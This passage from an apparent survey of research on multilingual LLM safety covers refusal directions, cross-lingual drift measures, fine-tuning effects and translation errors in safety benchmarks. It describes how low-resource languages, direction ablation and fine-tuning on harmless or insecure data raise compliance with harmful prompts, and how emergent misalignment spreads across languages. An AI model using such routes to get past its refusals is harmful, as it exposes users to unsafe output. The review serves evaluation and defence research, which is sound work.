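The causal test is hard to compare between languages when a model already complies with most harmful prompts. In Tajik, compliance starts at 92.0%, so removing a direction can raise it by 8 points at most. In Belarusian, there is room for a rise of 75 points. Ivanova therefore divides the rise by the room available:

Δ = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base)

c_base is the compliance rate before the test and c_post the rate during it. A value of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, and 0 means no change. For the English direction, compliance in Tajik rose by only 7.1 points, but Δ is 0.89. The English direction therefore accounts for most of the few refusals that Tajik prompts still receive.

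The correction magnifies small errors when compliance is already near the ceiling. One percentage point of compliance changes Δ by about 0.01 in English and 0.13 in Tajik. When directions from Bashkir and Tajik were tested on their own languages, Δ was −1.30 for Bashkir and 0.00 for Tajik. The negative value means the model refused more Bashkir prompts than before.

The Tajik direction has a substantial effect where the model would otherwise refuse. The published compliance rates give it a Δ of 0.30 in English and 0.63 in Belarusian. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English (0.01), though the rates give 0.25 in Belarusian. Ivanova concludes that directions from Tajik and Bashkir do not reliably affect refusal in any language, which is too strong for Tajik.

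A direction from a language with few refusals may also be a noisy estimate. Wang and colleagues' method first discards harmful prompts that the model seems unlikely to refuse. In Tajik, this probably leaves few prompts to average.

### Why one layer may miss the signal

Ivanova compared the languages at layer 30, the layer that worked best for English. The Bashkir direction there was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. But the similarity peaked at other layers, at about 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik.

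Comparing directions at one fixed layer assumes that the model reaches the same stage of processing at that layer in every language. If the model needs several more layers to represent the meaning of a Bashkir request, the two directions could look unrelated at layer 30 and similar at layer 37. The low silhouette scores also come from layer 30, so they may understate how well the model separates harmful Bashkir prompts in later layers.

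A harm signal that appears as late as layer 37 may be of little use, because the layers that turn it into a refusal may come earlier. Researchers could test this by choosing the best layer for each language separately and repeating the addition test there.

The shift may not be general. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) examined 18 languages in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that separation in low-resource languages did not recover in later layers. In Guaraní, a South American language, separation was near zero or negative throughout. The study did not include Bashkir or Tajik.

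### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. According to the paper's online summary, the harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, including the template text that follows the request.

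To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, researchers followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction instead, the model generally still answered "No", so that direction could produce a refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm.

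In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that a similar disconnection explains much of the language gap. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

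The researchers then built one direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. The scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, even where the model refused few harmful prompts. However, the scores of both groups shifted in low-resource languages. Harmful prompts in these languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so they were less likely to reach the range that leads to refusal.

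Language B shows this pattern, with an AUC of 1 even though the model refuses none of the harmful prompts in that language. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and lower-resource languages needed a larger amount, as expected from a downward shift. Some prompts still received no refusal, so the shift cannot fully explain the missing refusals.

One weakness in the evidence that models recognise harm in these languages is that PolyRefuse takes its harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, which differ in subject and style as well as in harm. A direction that partly tracks subject could score well without representing harmfulness in general. Aziz and colleagues also call their direction a harmfulness direction, but they take it from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

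Ifebi and colleagues paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar wording and length, so that a classifier would be less able to rely on subject and style. They then trained a simple classifier on the hidden states for each language. Its AUC was at least 0.85 in their 13 better-resourced languages, including Hindi and Swahili, so a harm signal was still detectable in those languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance in the late layers. A plausible explanation for failures to refuse in languages such as Swahili is therefore that models represent harm but do not act on it. For Yoruba, the two studies' results conflict, and the signal that Aziz and colleagues found may reflect subject more than harm.

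Ifebi and colleagues also found larger angles between languages than "near-parallel" would suggest. In the model's hidden state, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was 40–65° from the English direction in high-resource languages and about 85–90° in the lowest-resource group. They measured these angles between the weights of trained classifiers rather than between differences in means. Two classifiers trained on different English prompts might also differ in direction, so the increase from high-resource to lowest-resource languages is more informative than any single angle.

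### Processing through English

A shared refusal direction would be less surprising if models converted every language into something like English before deciding how to answer. Researchers often test for such a conversion with the "logit lens", which applies the model's final decoding step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and shows which token that state most resembles.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the same method on four open models, all larger than those in the refusal studies. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before the French words appeared in the final layers. Grammatical words such as "le" and "du" did not pass through English. When the models wrote in Mandarin, 71% of the words passed through English in Gemma 2 27B and 41%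 in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

A model's intermediate language does not have to be English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found a mixture of English and Japanese in the middle layers of models built for Japanese, which suggests that the intermediate language depends on the training data. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines whether the logit lens itself creates some of the pattern. The lens can only display tokens in the model's vocabulary, so if the tokeniser has no whole words in Amharic, the lens cannot show one, but it can still show an English word with a related meaning.

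*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) sets out two interpretations of the English-like states. The model may translate the input into English, or it may use a concept space shared by all its languages, where concepts lie closest to English words because most of the training text was English. Experiments that exchange hidden states between prompts favour the second interpretation. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes work in which researchers could change an answer's language and concept independently. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises the resulting account in three stages: the model maps the input into the shared space, processes the concepts, and maps the result into the output language.

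Schut and colleagues' steering results suggest an English bias in that space. They added vectors to make the models write about a chosen topic in another language, and vectors built from English sentences worked better than those built from sentences in that language.

Both interpretations would produce parallel refusal directions, so the refusal experiments cannot show which is correct. Under either one, refusal could still fail if a Tajik request reached the shared space in a weak or distorted form, or at a different layer. Schut and colleagues studied French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and there is little direct evidence of how models process languages with as little text as Tajik.

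### One direction or several

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification, even in English. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested had regions of directions, with up to five dimensions, that control refusal. They also found separate refusal directions that barely affected one another.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. The cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were clearly different. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way. They mainly changed the wording of the refusals, with some leading to safety warnings and others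 to statements that the model is not human. Joad and colleagues explain this by a core of shared features, plus others specific to particular subjects and styles.

Unlike the previous two studies, Ifebi and colleagues compared languages. They fitted five refusal directions in each of three models and measured the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts along each direction. Along the first direction in Qwen, the gap was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. The other four directions had gaps that were near zero or negative outside English, even though directions scored higher in the search if they worked in several languages.

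Refusal in other languages may therefore depend on one shared direction, while English has several. If so, a weak signal along the shared direction would matter less in English, where another direction could still trigger a refusal. This could help explain why refusal is more fragile in other languages, but no study has tested it directly. In the lowest-resource languages, even the first direction showed almost no gap.

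### Universal or graded

"Universal" is a reasonable description for languages in which a model already refuses most harmful prompts, a condition that the title of Wang and colleagues' paper also includes. In the open models they tested, the description fits 13 of the 14 languages in PolyRefuse, including Thai and Arabic. It also fits Belarusian, although the models comply with more harmful prompts in that language.

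Ivanova's term "graded" is a better description of refusal in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance by about half in each language, although the Yoruba result comes from a different model. It would not have this effect if refusal in these languages used an entirely separate mechanism. The directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik work much less well when applied to English.

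Refusal rates depend on the model as well as the language. Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma 2 refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 72.7% in Amharic, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 22.9% and 4.4% of the same prompts. Whether the refusal direction derived from English prompts works in a low-resource language therefore has to be tested in each model.

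## Measuring how far a language drifts from the English safety signal

To test a refusal direction, researchers have to rerun the model in every language with the direction added or removed. As a shortcut, several have proposed a single number for representational drift, the change in a model's hidden states when the same request appears in another language. The proposed measures respond to different things, and one does not use hidden states at all, so a large drift does not necessarily mean a loss of safety.

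### The retained component

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal survives in another language. They took the English refusal direction, r_en, and calculated the same difference in means for the other language. The result is that language's displacement, r_ℓ. The signed retained component is the part of r_ℓ that lies along r_en, as a percentage of r_en:

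retained component = (r_ℓ · r_en) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. For Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, the fraction is 4.73/17.32, so the retained component is 27.3%. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower along the English direction than harmless prompts in the same language.

The formula can also be written as

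retained component = cosine similarity × (length of r_ℓ / length of r_en) × 100

The Swahili displacement has a cosine similarity of 0.463 with the English direction, so it must be about 59% as long as the English one. Even if it pointed exactly in the English direction, the retained component would be only 59%. A low retained component can therefore mean that the displacement points in the wrong direction, is too short, or both.

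The three invented languages from the discussion of refusal directions, where the English direction was (4, 0), show the difference.

| | Displacement | Cosine with English | Length relative to English | Retained component | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | (1, 0) | 1 | 25% | 25% | 1 of 3 |
| Language B | (4, 0) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Language C | (0, 4) | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 of 3 |

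Language B has a perfect retained component, yet the model refuses none of the harmful prompts in that language. Subtracting one average from the other removes any shift that affects all prompts equally, so the retained component cannot reflect the downward shift that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong and colleagues built a dataset called LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should refuse. They used Google Translate to translate the questions into Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a localised version of each prompt in wording more natural to their community. The table gives the retained component at layer 16, first for the literal translations and then for the localised versions.

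| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, every value is below 10%, and half of them are negative. The published cosines imply that the literal displacements are 28% to 60% as long as the English direction, so their shorter length alone would leave values far above 10%. The values are low mainly because the displacements point in a different direction from the English one, with cosines between about −0.15 and 0.14 in every case except Swahili in Llama.

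Localising the prompts changed the retained component by at most 3.2 percentage points. The literal and localised displacements were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the two versions as similar in meaning but do not pass that meaning on to their safety mechanisms.

The high cosines are weaker evidence than they seem. Both displacements subtract the same harmless average, so both include any general difference between that set and the Do-Not-Answer questions. The cosines also compare averages, which can match even if individual pairs do not. Some of the localisation was slight. One published Swahili pair, a request for help opening a fake bank account, differs only in the word for "fake" ("bandia" or "feki"). The result is little evidence about prompts whose harm depends on local knowledge.

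### Why low retention is hard to interpret

The harmless prompts came from a different source in almost every language: a prompt safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel English and Twi text for Twi, and versions of Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset, for the others. Each displacement therefore reflects differences in subject and style as well as harm, which could lower the cosine with English even if the model represented harm identically in both languages.

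Oppong and colleagues also make no comparison with a language in which refusal works. They argue that a suitable control would be a moderately resourced language with safety training, and that models of this size offer none. But Wang and colleagues found that the same Llama model complied with only 10.0% of harmful prompts in Thai, so Thai might have served. Without a comparable figure for a control language, it is unclear whether 27% is a weak signal or a normal one.

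The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and no explicit safety training in the four African languages, and they often failed to understand the prompts. Qwen answered a Twi question in French and mistook the language for Wolof, and Mistral produced strings that are not Amharic words. Oppong and colleagues cite one of Mistral's Swahili answers, about finding a buyer for stolen goods, as a case where the model clearly understood the request and complied. But according to the annotation beside that example, Mistral failed to understand the literal prompt and had only a limited understanding of the localised one.

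To connect the geometry to behaviour, the researchers calculated how likely the models were to begin a response with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "Samahani". The average probability was 1.05% after literal prompts and 1.15% after localised ones. There is no equivalent figure for English, and the measure does not count refusals that use different wording. The probabilities also correspond poorly to the retained component. Hausa had by far the highest refusal probability for literal prompts (3.57%), although its retained component was close to zero in all three models. Twi had a positive retained component in every model but a refusal probability of 0.23%.

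Even measures taken from the same hidden states can give conflicting results. A classifier trained on English prompts assigned a raised probability of being harmful to the Swahili prompts given to Mistral, although their retained component was negative.

Oppong and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational. Ivanova's experiment on Qwen2.5-14B shows that a retained component near zero at one layer does not rule out the English direction influencing refusals in that language. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, so its retained component would have been close to zero. Yet removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, which eliminated about four fifths of refusals.

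### A drift measure based on refusal rates

Refusal Centroid Drift sounds like another measure of hidden states. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, introduced it with a benchmark of 14 harmful prompts per language in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, all spoken in Nigeria. "Centroid" is a term for the centre of a cluster of hidden states, but the formula contains only refusal rates:

drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English)

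Faruna tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, and acknowledges that the measure does not capture internal geometry. The model refused about 90% of the English prompts. The published drift values equal the simple difference between the two refusal rates and do not match the formula.

| Language | Refusal rate | Published drift | Drift from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
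| Igbo | 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

With 14 prompts, one answer changes a refusal rate by about 7 points, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala comes from about three answers.

The comparison with English has two larger problems. First, the English prompts are blunt requests, while the others wrap the request in a story, a historical setting or a cultural tradition. Faruna argues that language matters more than this framing, but the published comparison changes both at once. Running the same framed prompts in English would separate the two effects. Second, the program that labels the answers searches for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it can count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. It can also make the opposite error, because it tends to count very short answers as refusals.

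*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) examined the same four languages in open models. Forcing the English refusal direction onto the hidden states increased refusals in all four, so the later stages of these models can turn the English signal into a refusal in Igala or Hausa. This does not show that the models recognise harm in those languages, because the experiment supplies the signal from outside. The same method failed in Arabic in every model. According to the paper, a high starting refusal rate cannot explain the failure, since Qwen2.5 7B refused only 11% of the Arabic prompts before the intervention. A language's resources therefore do not reliably predict whether the English direction works in it.

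### When drift changes a decision

A large change in the hidden states need not change whether a model refuses. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, set out the mathematics for a model or filter that refuses whenever a safety score is above a threshold. A "semantic fiber" is a set of prompts that people have checked and judged to have the same intent, such as a request and its translations. The margin of a prompt x is

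M(x) = u · h(x) − τ

where h(x) is the hidden state, u is the direction that the score reads and τ is the threshold. A positive margin means refusal.

Suppose the refusal threshold is 4. If a request scores 9 in English and 5 in Swahili, the drift is 4 points, but the system refuses both versions. If another request scores 4.2 in English and 3.9 in Swahili, the drift is only 0.3, but the system refuses only the English version. A drop in score changes the decision only if it exceeds the English margin, which is the English score minus the threshold.

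This leads to a certificate, a guarantee that no version in a defined set will get through. If m is the English margin and D is the largest drop that any permitted change of language or wording can cause, then

lowest possible margin = m − D

If D is smaller than m, the system refuses every version. To calculate D, Ahnouch and Elaachak describe the hidden state as a sum of known features plus a small unexplained part. They find the most that a permitted change in the features can lower the score, then add an allowance for the unexplained part. In the first example, m is 5. If the features can lower the score by at most 3 and the unexplained part by at most 1, D is 4 and every version keeps a margin of at least 1.

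The guarantee covers only the changes that the testers listed, so a new slang version of the request could still get through. It also applies to the score rather than to the chat model's answer, which depends on later layers as well.

Ahnouch and Elaachak tested the idea mainly on artificial hidden states. In one simulation, they built three sets in which changing the language always moved the hidden state by the same distance. The share of cases refused in English but not in the other language was 0% in the first set, 1.5% in the second and 30.7% in the third. Distance alone therefore could not predict how often changing the language would bypass refusal.

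### Three causes of the same drift

The same drop in score can have different causes that need different repairs. Suppose that harm adds (1, 0) to a hidden state and that the safety score is the state's first number. In each row of the table, translation lowers the score by 0.5. The second and third columns are invented, and the fourth comes from Ahnouch and Elaachak's simulations.

| Diagnosis | Translation adds | Weights that ignore translation | Drift removed by the best usable score |
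|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly chosen score | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 71.0% |
| Unstable correction | (−0.5, 0.01) | (1, 50) | 12.7% |
| Collision | (−0.5, 0) | None | 0% |

In the first row, a score that adds the two numbers still rises by 1 for harm but no longer changes with translation, so developers need to replace only the score. In the second row, the exact correction multiplies the second number by 50, so a random error of 0.05 in that number would change the score by 2.5, which is more than the harm signal. A partial correction is safer. In the third row, translation moves the state along the same line as harm, so any linear score that changes with harm also changes with translation. Developers would have to change the model's representation.

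To tell the cases apart, Ahnouch and Elaachak calculate the least sensitivity to language that any suitable score could have:

χ = min ‖Wᵀr‖, subject to r · w = 1

Here w is the harm direction, the columns of W are the directions in which language moves the hidden state, and r is a candidate score. The condition r · w = 1 keeps the response to harm fixed. An exact correction exists only if χ is zero. With w scaled to length 1, the shortest exact correction then has length 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and the space spanned by the columns of W. This length is 1.4 at 45° and about 57 at 1°, and errors grow in proportion to it.

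In the simulations, the three cases had identical safety scores before any repair, so refusal rates could not have distinguished them. A low retained component can't distinguish them either.

Ahnouch and Elaachak also ran part of the analysis on a real multilingual sentence encoder, using 300 professionally translated sentences. The result resembled the second row. The exact correction made drift worse on new sentences, while a partial correction reduced drift by 7% in the languages used to build it and by 13% in three others. But the sentences were ordinary news text and the score measured similarity to a harmless English query, so the test doesn't show which diagnosis fits refusals in Swahili or Twi.

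### Drift caused by later training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small dataset for a particular task or language, which can also shift its safety signal. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied 357 models, including six originals and 351 fine-tuned versions. Most had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

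The training data contained 1,000 harmless prompts and answers in English, which the researchers translated into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They trained each version on one language, then gave it 440 harmful prompts in English. Versions trained on a language other than English also received the same prompts in that language. The table shows how often three of the models complied with the English prompts.

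| Model | Before training | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The fall in Qwen probably does not mean the model became safer, because it also complied less with harmless requests, which is a sign of general damage. Elsewhere, general ability did not consistently explain the changes.

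The results also depended on the test language. Hindi training raised Llama 3.2 1B's compliance with harmful prompts in English but lowered it in Hindi, from 23.0% to 13.7%. Gemma 3 4B's compliance in English hardly changed after English training, but its compliance in Portuguese quadrupled after Portuguese training. A developer who fine-tunes a model in Portuguese and tests it only in English could miss such a change.

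Hawkins and colleagues then measured how far training had moved each model's safety direction. They compared 44 harmful with 44 harmless English prompts before and after training, at a layer about 80% of the way through the model. In five of the six models, training in English moved the direction further than training in any other language, but often changed the compliance rate least. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, small shifts came with more refusals. The two smallest models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, showed no consistent pattern.

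Hawkins and colleagues suggest that small shifts leave a model uncertain, and that some model families then default to complying and others to refusing. A simpler explanation is that their measure records how far the safety direction moved but not which way. English training may move it a long way without lowering the scores of harmful prompts, while a short move in another direction could lower them. Their plots give this some support, since the versions trained on English lie apart from the others. Both explanations are tentative because each model had only nine training languages.

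Poor translation may explain some of the Irish results, because reviewers rated 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. A smaller test on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using only English and Hindi, also found mixed effects. Compliance with English prompts generally fell in the two Qwen models but rose in Llama 3.1 8B, this time more after English training than after Hindi training.

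### Misalignment that spreads between languages

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tested whether this spreads between languages in Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on insecure English text and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

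Misalignment appeared in all eight languages and was strongest in those whose hidden states overlapped most with a misalignment direction that the languages seem to share. Shared representations can apparently carry the effects of harmful English training into other languages, just as they may carry those of English safety training. A language that the model represents similarly to English may therefore be better protected by the original safety training but more affected if someone later trains the model on harmful English data.

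The overlap is a correlation. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found such a direction in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and inserted it into another model that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.83% of the second model's answers misaligned, which shows that a direction can cause misalignment. It does not show that overlap explains the differences between languages in Tiny Aya.

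*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the dataset, the model and the training method. Its benchmark compares each model trained on harmful data with one trained on matched harmless data. Cross-lingual studies need the same control, because Hawkins and colleagues found that training on harmless data alone can sharply increase compliance.

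Evaluators also need to separate misalignment from confusion. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a Tiny Aya model gave confused answers to about 30% of harmful mixed-language prompts before any fine-tuning, and to about 44–45% after fine-tuning in English. If a judge can only label answers as refusals or failures, some of this confusion could look like misalignment that has spread from English.

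## Whether safe and unsafe labels survive translation

A multilingual safety test depends on three labels. The prompt label records whether the request is harmful, the answer label records whether the model behaved unsafely, and a judge or guard model's label estimates one of the other two. Translation can make each label wrong for a different reason.

A MultiJail prompt about car theft shows how the errors can combine. The English version asks how to hot-wire a car without the alarm going off. The Bengali version asks how to warm a car, but the dataset still counts it as harmful. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Bengali prompt on their 61 model configurations, GPT-5.2 graded only 42.9% of the answers safe. Some models may have guessed the original meaning from the mention of an alarm. The grading scale may also have lowered the figure, because both of its safe grades describe refusals and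 a helpful answer to a harmless question has no obvious grade.

### An audit of MultiJail's translations

Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to compare all 315 English prompts with their translations, which made 945 pairs. The raters gave 40 pairs one of the two lowest grades on a five-point scale and found noticeable problems in another 66. This means 11% of the translations were flawed, although native speakers had produced them and other native speakers had checked a sample.

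The researchers then looked at the 50 prompt-language pairs with the largest τ, which in their item response model is the extra difficulty of a prompt in a particular language. Six were severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

| English prompt | Language | Meaning of the translation | τ | Answers graded safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wire a car | Bengali | Warm a car | 8.20 | 42.9% |
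| Hot-wire a car | Chinese | Start a car by connecting wires | 2.41 | 88.0% |
| Sell drugs to children | Bengali | Sell medicine to children | 5.19 | 69.6% |
| Drug someone's drink | Chinese | Secretly drink someone's drink | 1.80 | 91.1% |
| Drug someone's drink | Bengali | Drink someone's drink | 1.67 | 93.9% |
| Attack a country with nuclear weapons | Bengali | Let a country build nuclear weapons | 1.33 | 69.2% |

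All six translations removed or softened the harm. A model is less likely to refuse a softer request, and the test may record its answer as a safety failure. The Chinese hot-wiring prompt is still harmful, so a detailed answer to it would be a real failure. With the Bengali prompt, the test may count a harmless answer as a failure.

Translation quality nevertheless explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Its correlation with τ was about −0.10 when quality was measured automatically and −0.01 when native speakers rated it. Because these are rank correlations, the few extreme values that come from bad translations have little effect on them.

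The automatic measures also correlated only weakly with native speakers' ratings, averaging 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. No native speaker rated the translations into Swahili or Javanese, the two languages where large gaps were most common, so the 1% figure is less certain for them.

A prompt that is mislabelled in the original stays mislabelled in every language, however good the translation. For example, one MultiJail prompt asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English prompts by their wording alone, and it rated 45 of the 315 (14.3%) as benign or mostly harmless. These ratings come from a model rather than native speakers, but they suggest that the dataset sometimes penalises a model for being helpful.

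The native speakers also examined 30 outliers whose translations they had rated perfect, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Bengali prompt asks for an American's Social Security number, an identifier that some countries lack. In 5 of the 12, the prompt also struck the annotator as less threatening, less specific or different in formality. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues treat such mismatches only as a plausible cause.

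### Which harms keep their force

Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, while abstract harms such as discrimination transfer better. The hot-wiring prompt accounts for much of this pattern. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average τ, at 4.02, but at least 8 of its 18 entries are the hot-wiring prompt in different languages. Without those eight, theft's average falls to about 2.1, slightly below discrimination's 2.17. Weapons and property crime still average about 2.7, so a smaller difference between physical and abstract harms remains.

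Mistranslation cannot fully explain the hot-wiring prompt either. Its τ in Thai was 7.92, yet the Thai version was not among the severe mistranslations. "Hot-wire" may be an unusually strong warning sign in English, and other languages may describe the act with more ordinary words.

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, compared two other kinds of harm. Their benchmark, CompositeHarm, has 140 adversarially worded prompts, which use role-play or disguised instructions, and 140 prompts about real-world harms such as fraud and hate speech. They machine-translated the prompts from English into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations. The table gives the average for three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

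| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Shukla and colleagues report that the rate of harmful answers rose more steeply for the adversarial prompts than for the real-world ones. They conclude that safety training relies on patterns in English wording, and that translation disrupts these patterns more than it disrupts the meaning of a harm such as fraud.

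The evidence for this is weak. The researchers did not check their judge, Llama-3.3-70B, against human labels. They also say that the real-world prompts contributed little to the results and mostly produced invented or irrelevant answers. If those prompts rarely worked in any language, a smaller rise is to be expected. The prompts come from a benchmark for models that also read images, so the text alone may not convey all of the harm.

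In the last column, the share of answers that are neither refusals nor harmful is the same in English as in Gujarati, and larger than in Hindi. This also contradicts Shukla and colleagues' argument, which says that the share is much smaller in English and treats its growth in the other languages as a sign of failing safety.

Other tests support the finding about adversarial wording. In the part of XSafety that Zhang and colleagues used, the largest gaps were in unsafe instructions and "goal hijacking", prompts meant to divert the model from its task. In the joint government exercise, protection against jailbreaks was especially weak in languages other than English.

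### The same label in twelve languages

Safety labels on answers can differ between languages even when the prompts mean the same thing. *IndicSafe* measured how often this happens, using 500 prompts written in English about South Asian issues such as caste, religion and politics. A quarter of these were harmless controls. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 South Asian languages, ten models answered them, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

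A model's answers received the same label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of the prompts. *IndicSafe* concludes that identical prompts lead to different judgements in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. This makes the inconsistency sound much worse than it is, because a prompt counts as inconsistent even if only one of its 12 labels differs.

| Chance of the usual label in each language | Usual label in 2 languages | Usual label in all 12 |
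|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 54% |
| 90% | 81% | 28% |
| 85% | 72% | 14% |
| 80% | 64% | 7% |

A result of 12.8% would be expected if the label in each language independently matched the usual one about 84% of the time. Real labels are not independent, so this is only an illustration. On a less strict measure of consistency, the models scored between 58.0% (Mistral 7B) and 84.8% (Grok-3).

The label definitions create some of the disagreement. Under GPT-4o's instructions, a safe answer may contain "an appropriate refusal", but refusals also have their own label. A model that refuses in all 12 languages could therefore be labelled "safe" in some and "refusal" in others, and the strict measure would count it as inconsistent. Combining the two labels would avoid this. The instructions also count factually incorrect answers as unsafe, so a model that makes more factual errors in Odia could appear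 less safe in that language.

*IndicSafe*'s limit of 200 tokens per answer in every language probably adds to the problem. In one published example, GPT-4o labelled a Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete. Many tokenisers split Odia heavily, and it accounted for five of the ten model-language pairs with the highest rates of ambiguous answers, including a Qwen model at 53.8%.

The judge's mistakes reduce the agreement further. In a check of 400 answers, the researchers found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If such errors occurred independently in each language, even a perfectly consistent model would get the same label in all 12 languages for only about 22% of prompts.

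Some translations were also faulty. Reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 prompts and replaced 28, or 3.9%. If the unchecked prompts have the same error rate, about 200 of them are faulty.

These problems make 12.8% a poor estimate of how often changing the language changes a model's behaviour, but some of the differences are real. Vij and colleagues examined prompts for which human annotators had accepted a model's answer in English but not in another language, or the reverse. More than 80% of these mismatches came from real differences in content rather than from the annotators' subjectivity. In the Cantonese comparison, the unacceptable answer was about equally likely to be in English or Cantonese, so inconsistency between languages does not always mean that English is safer.

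### Judge models and human annotators

A judge can create or hide a gap between languages if its error rate varies. Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to a share p of prompts. If the judge misses a share m of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, then

measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

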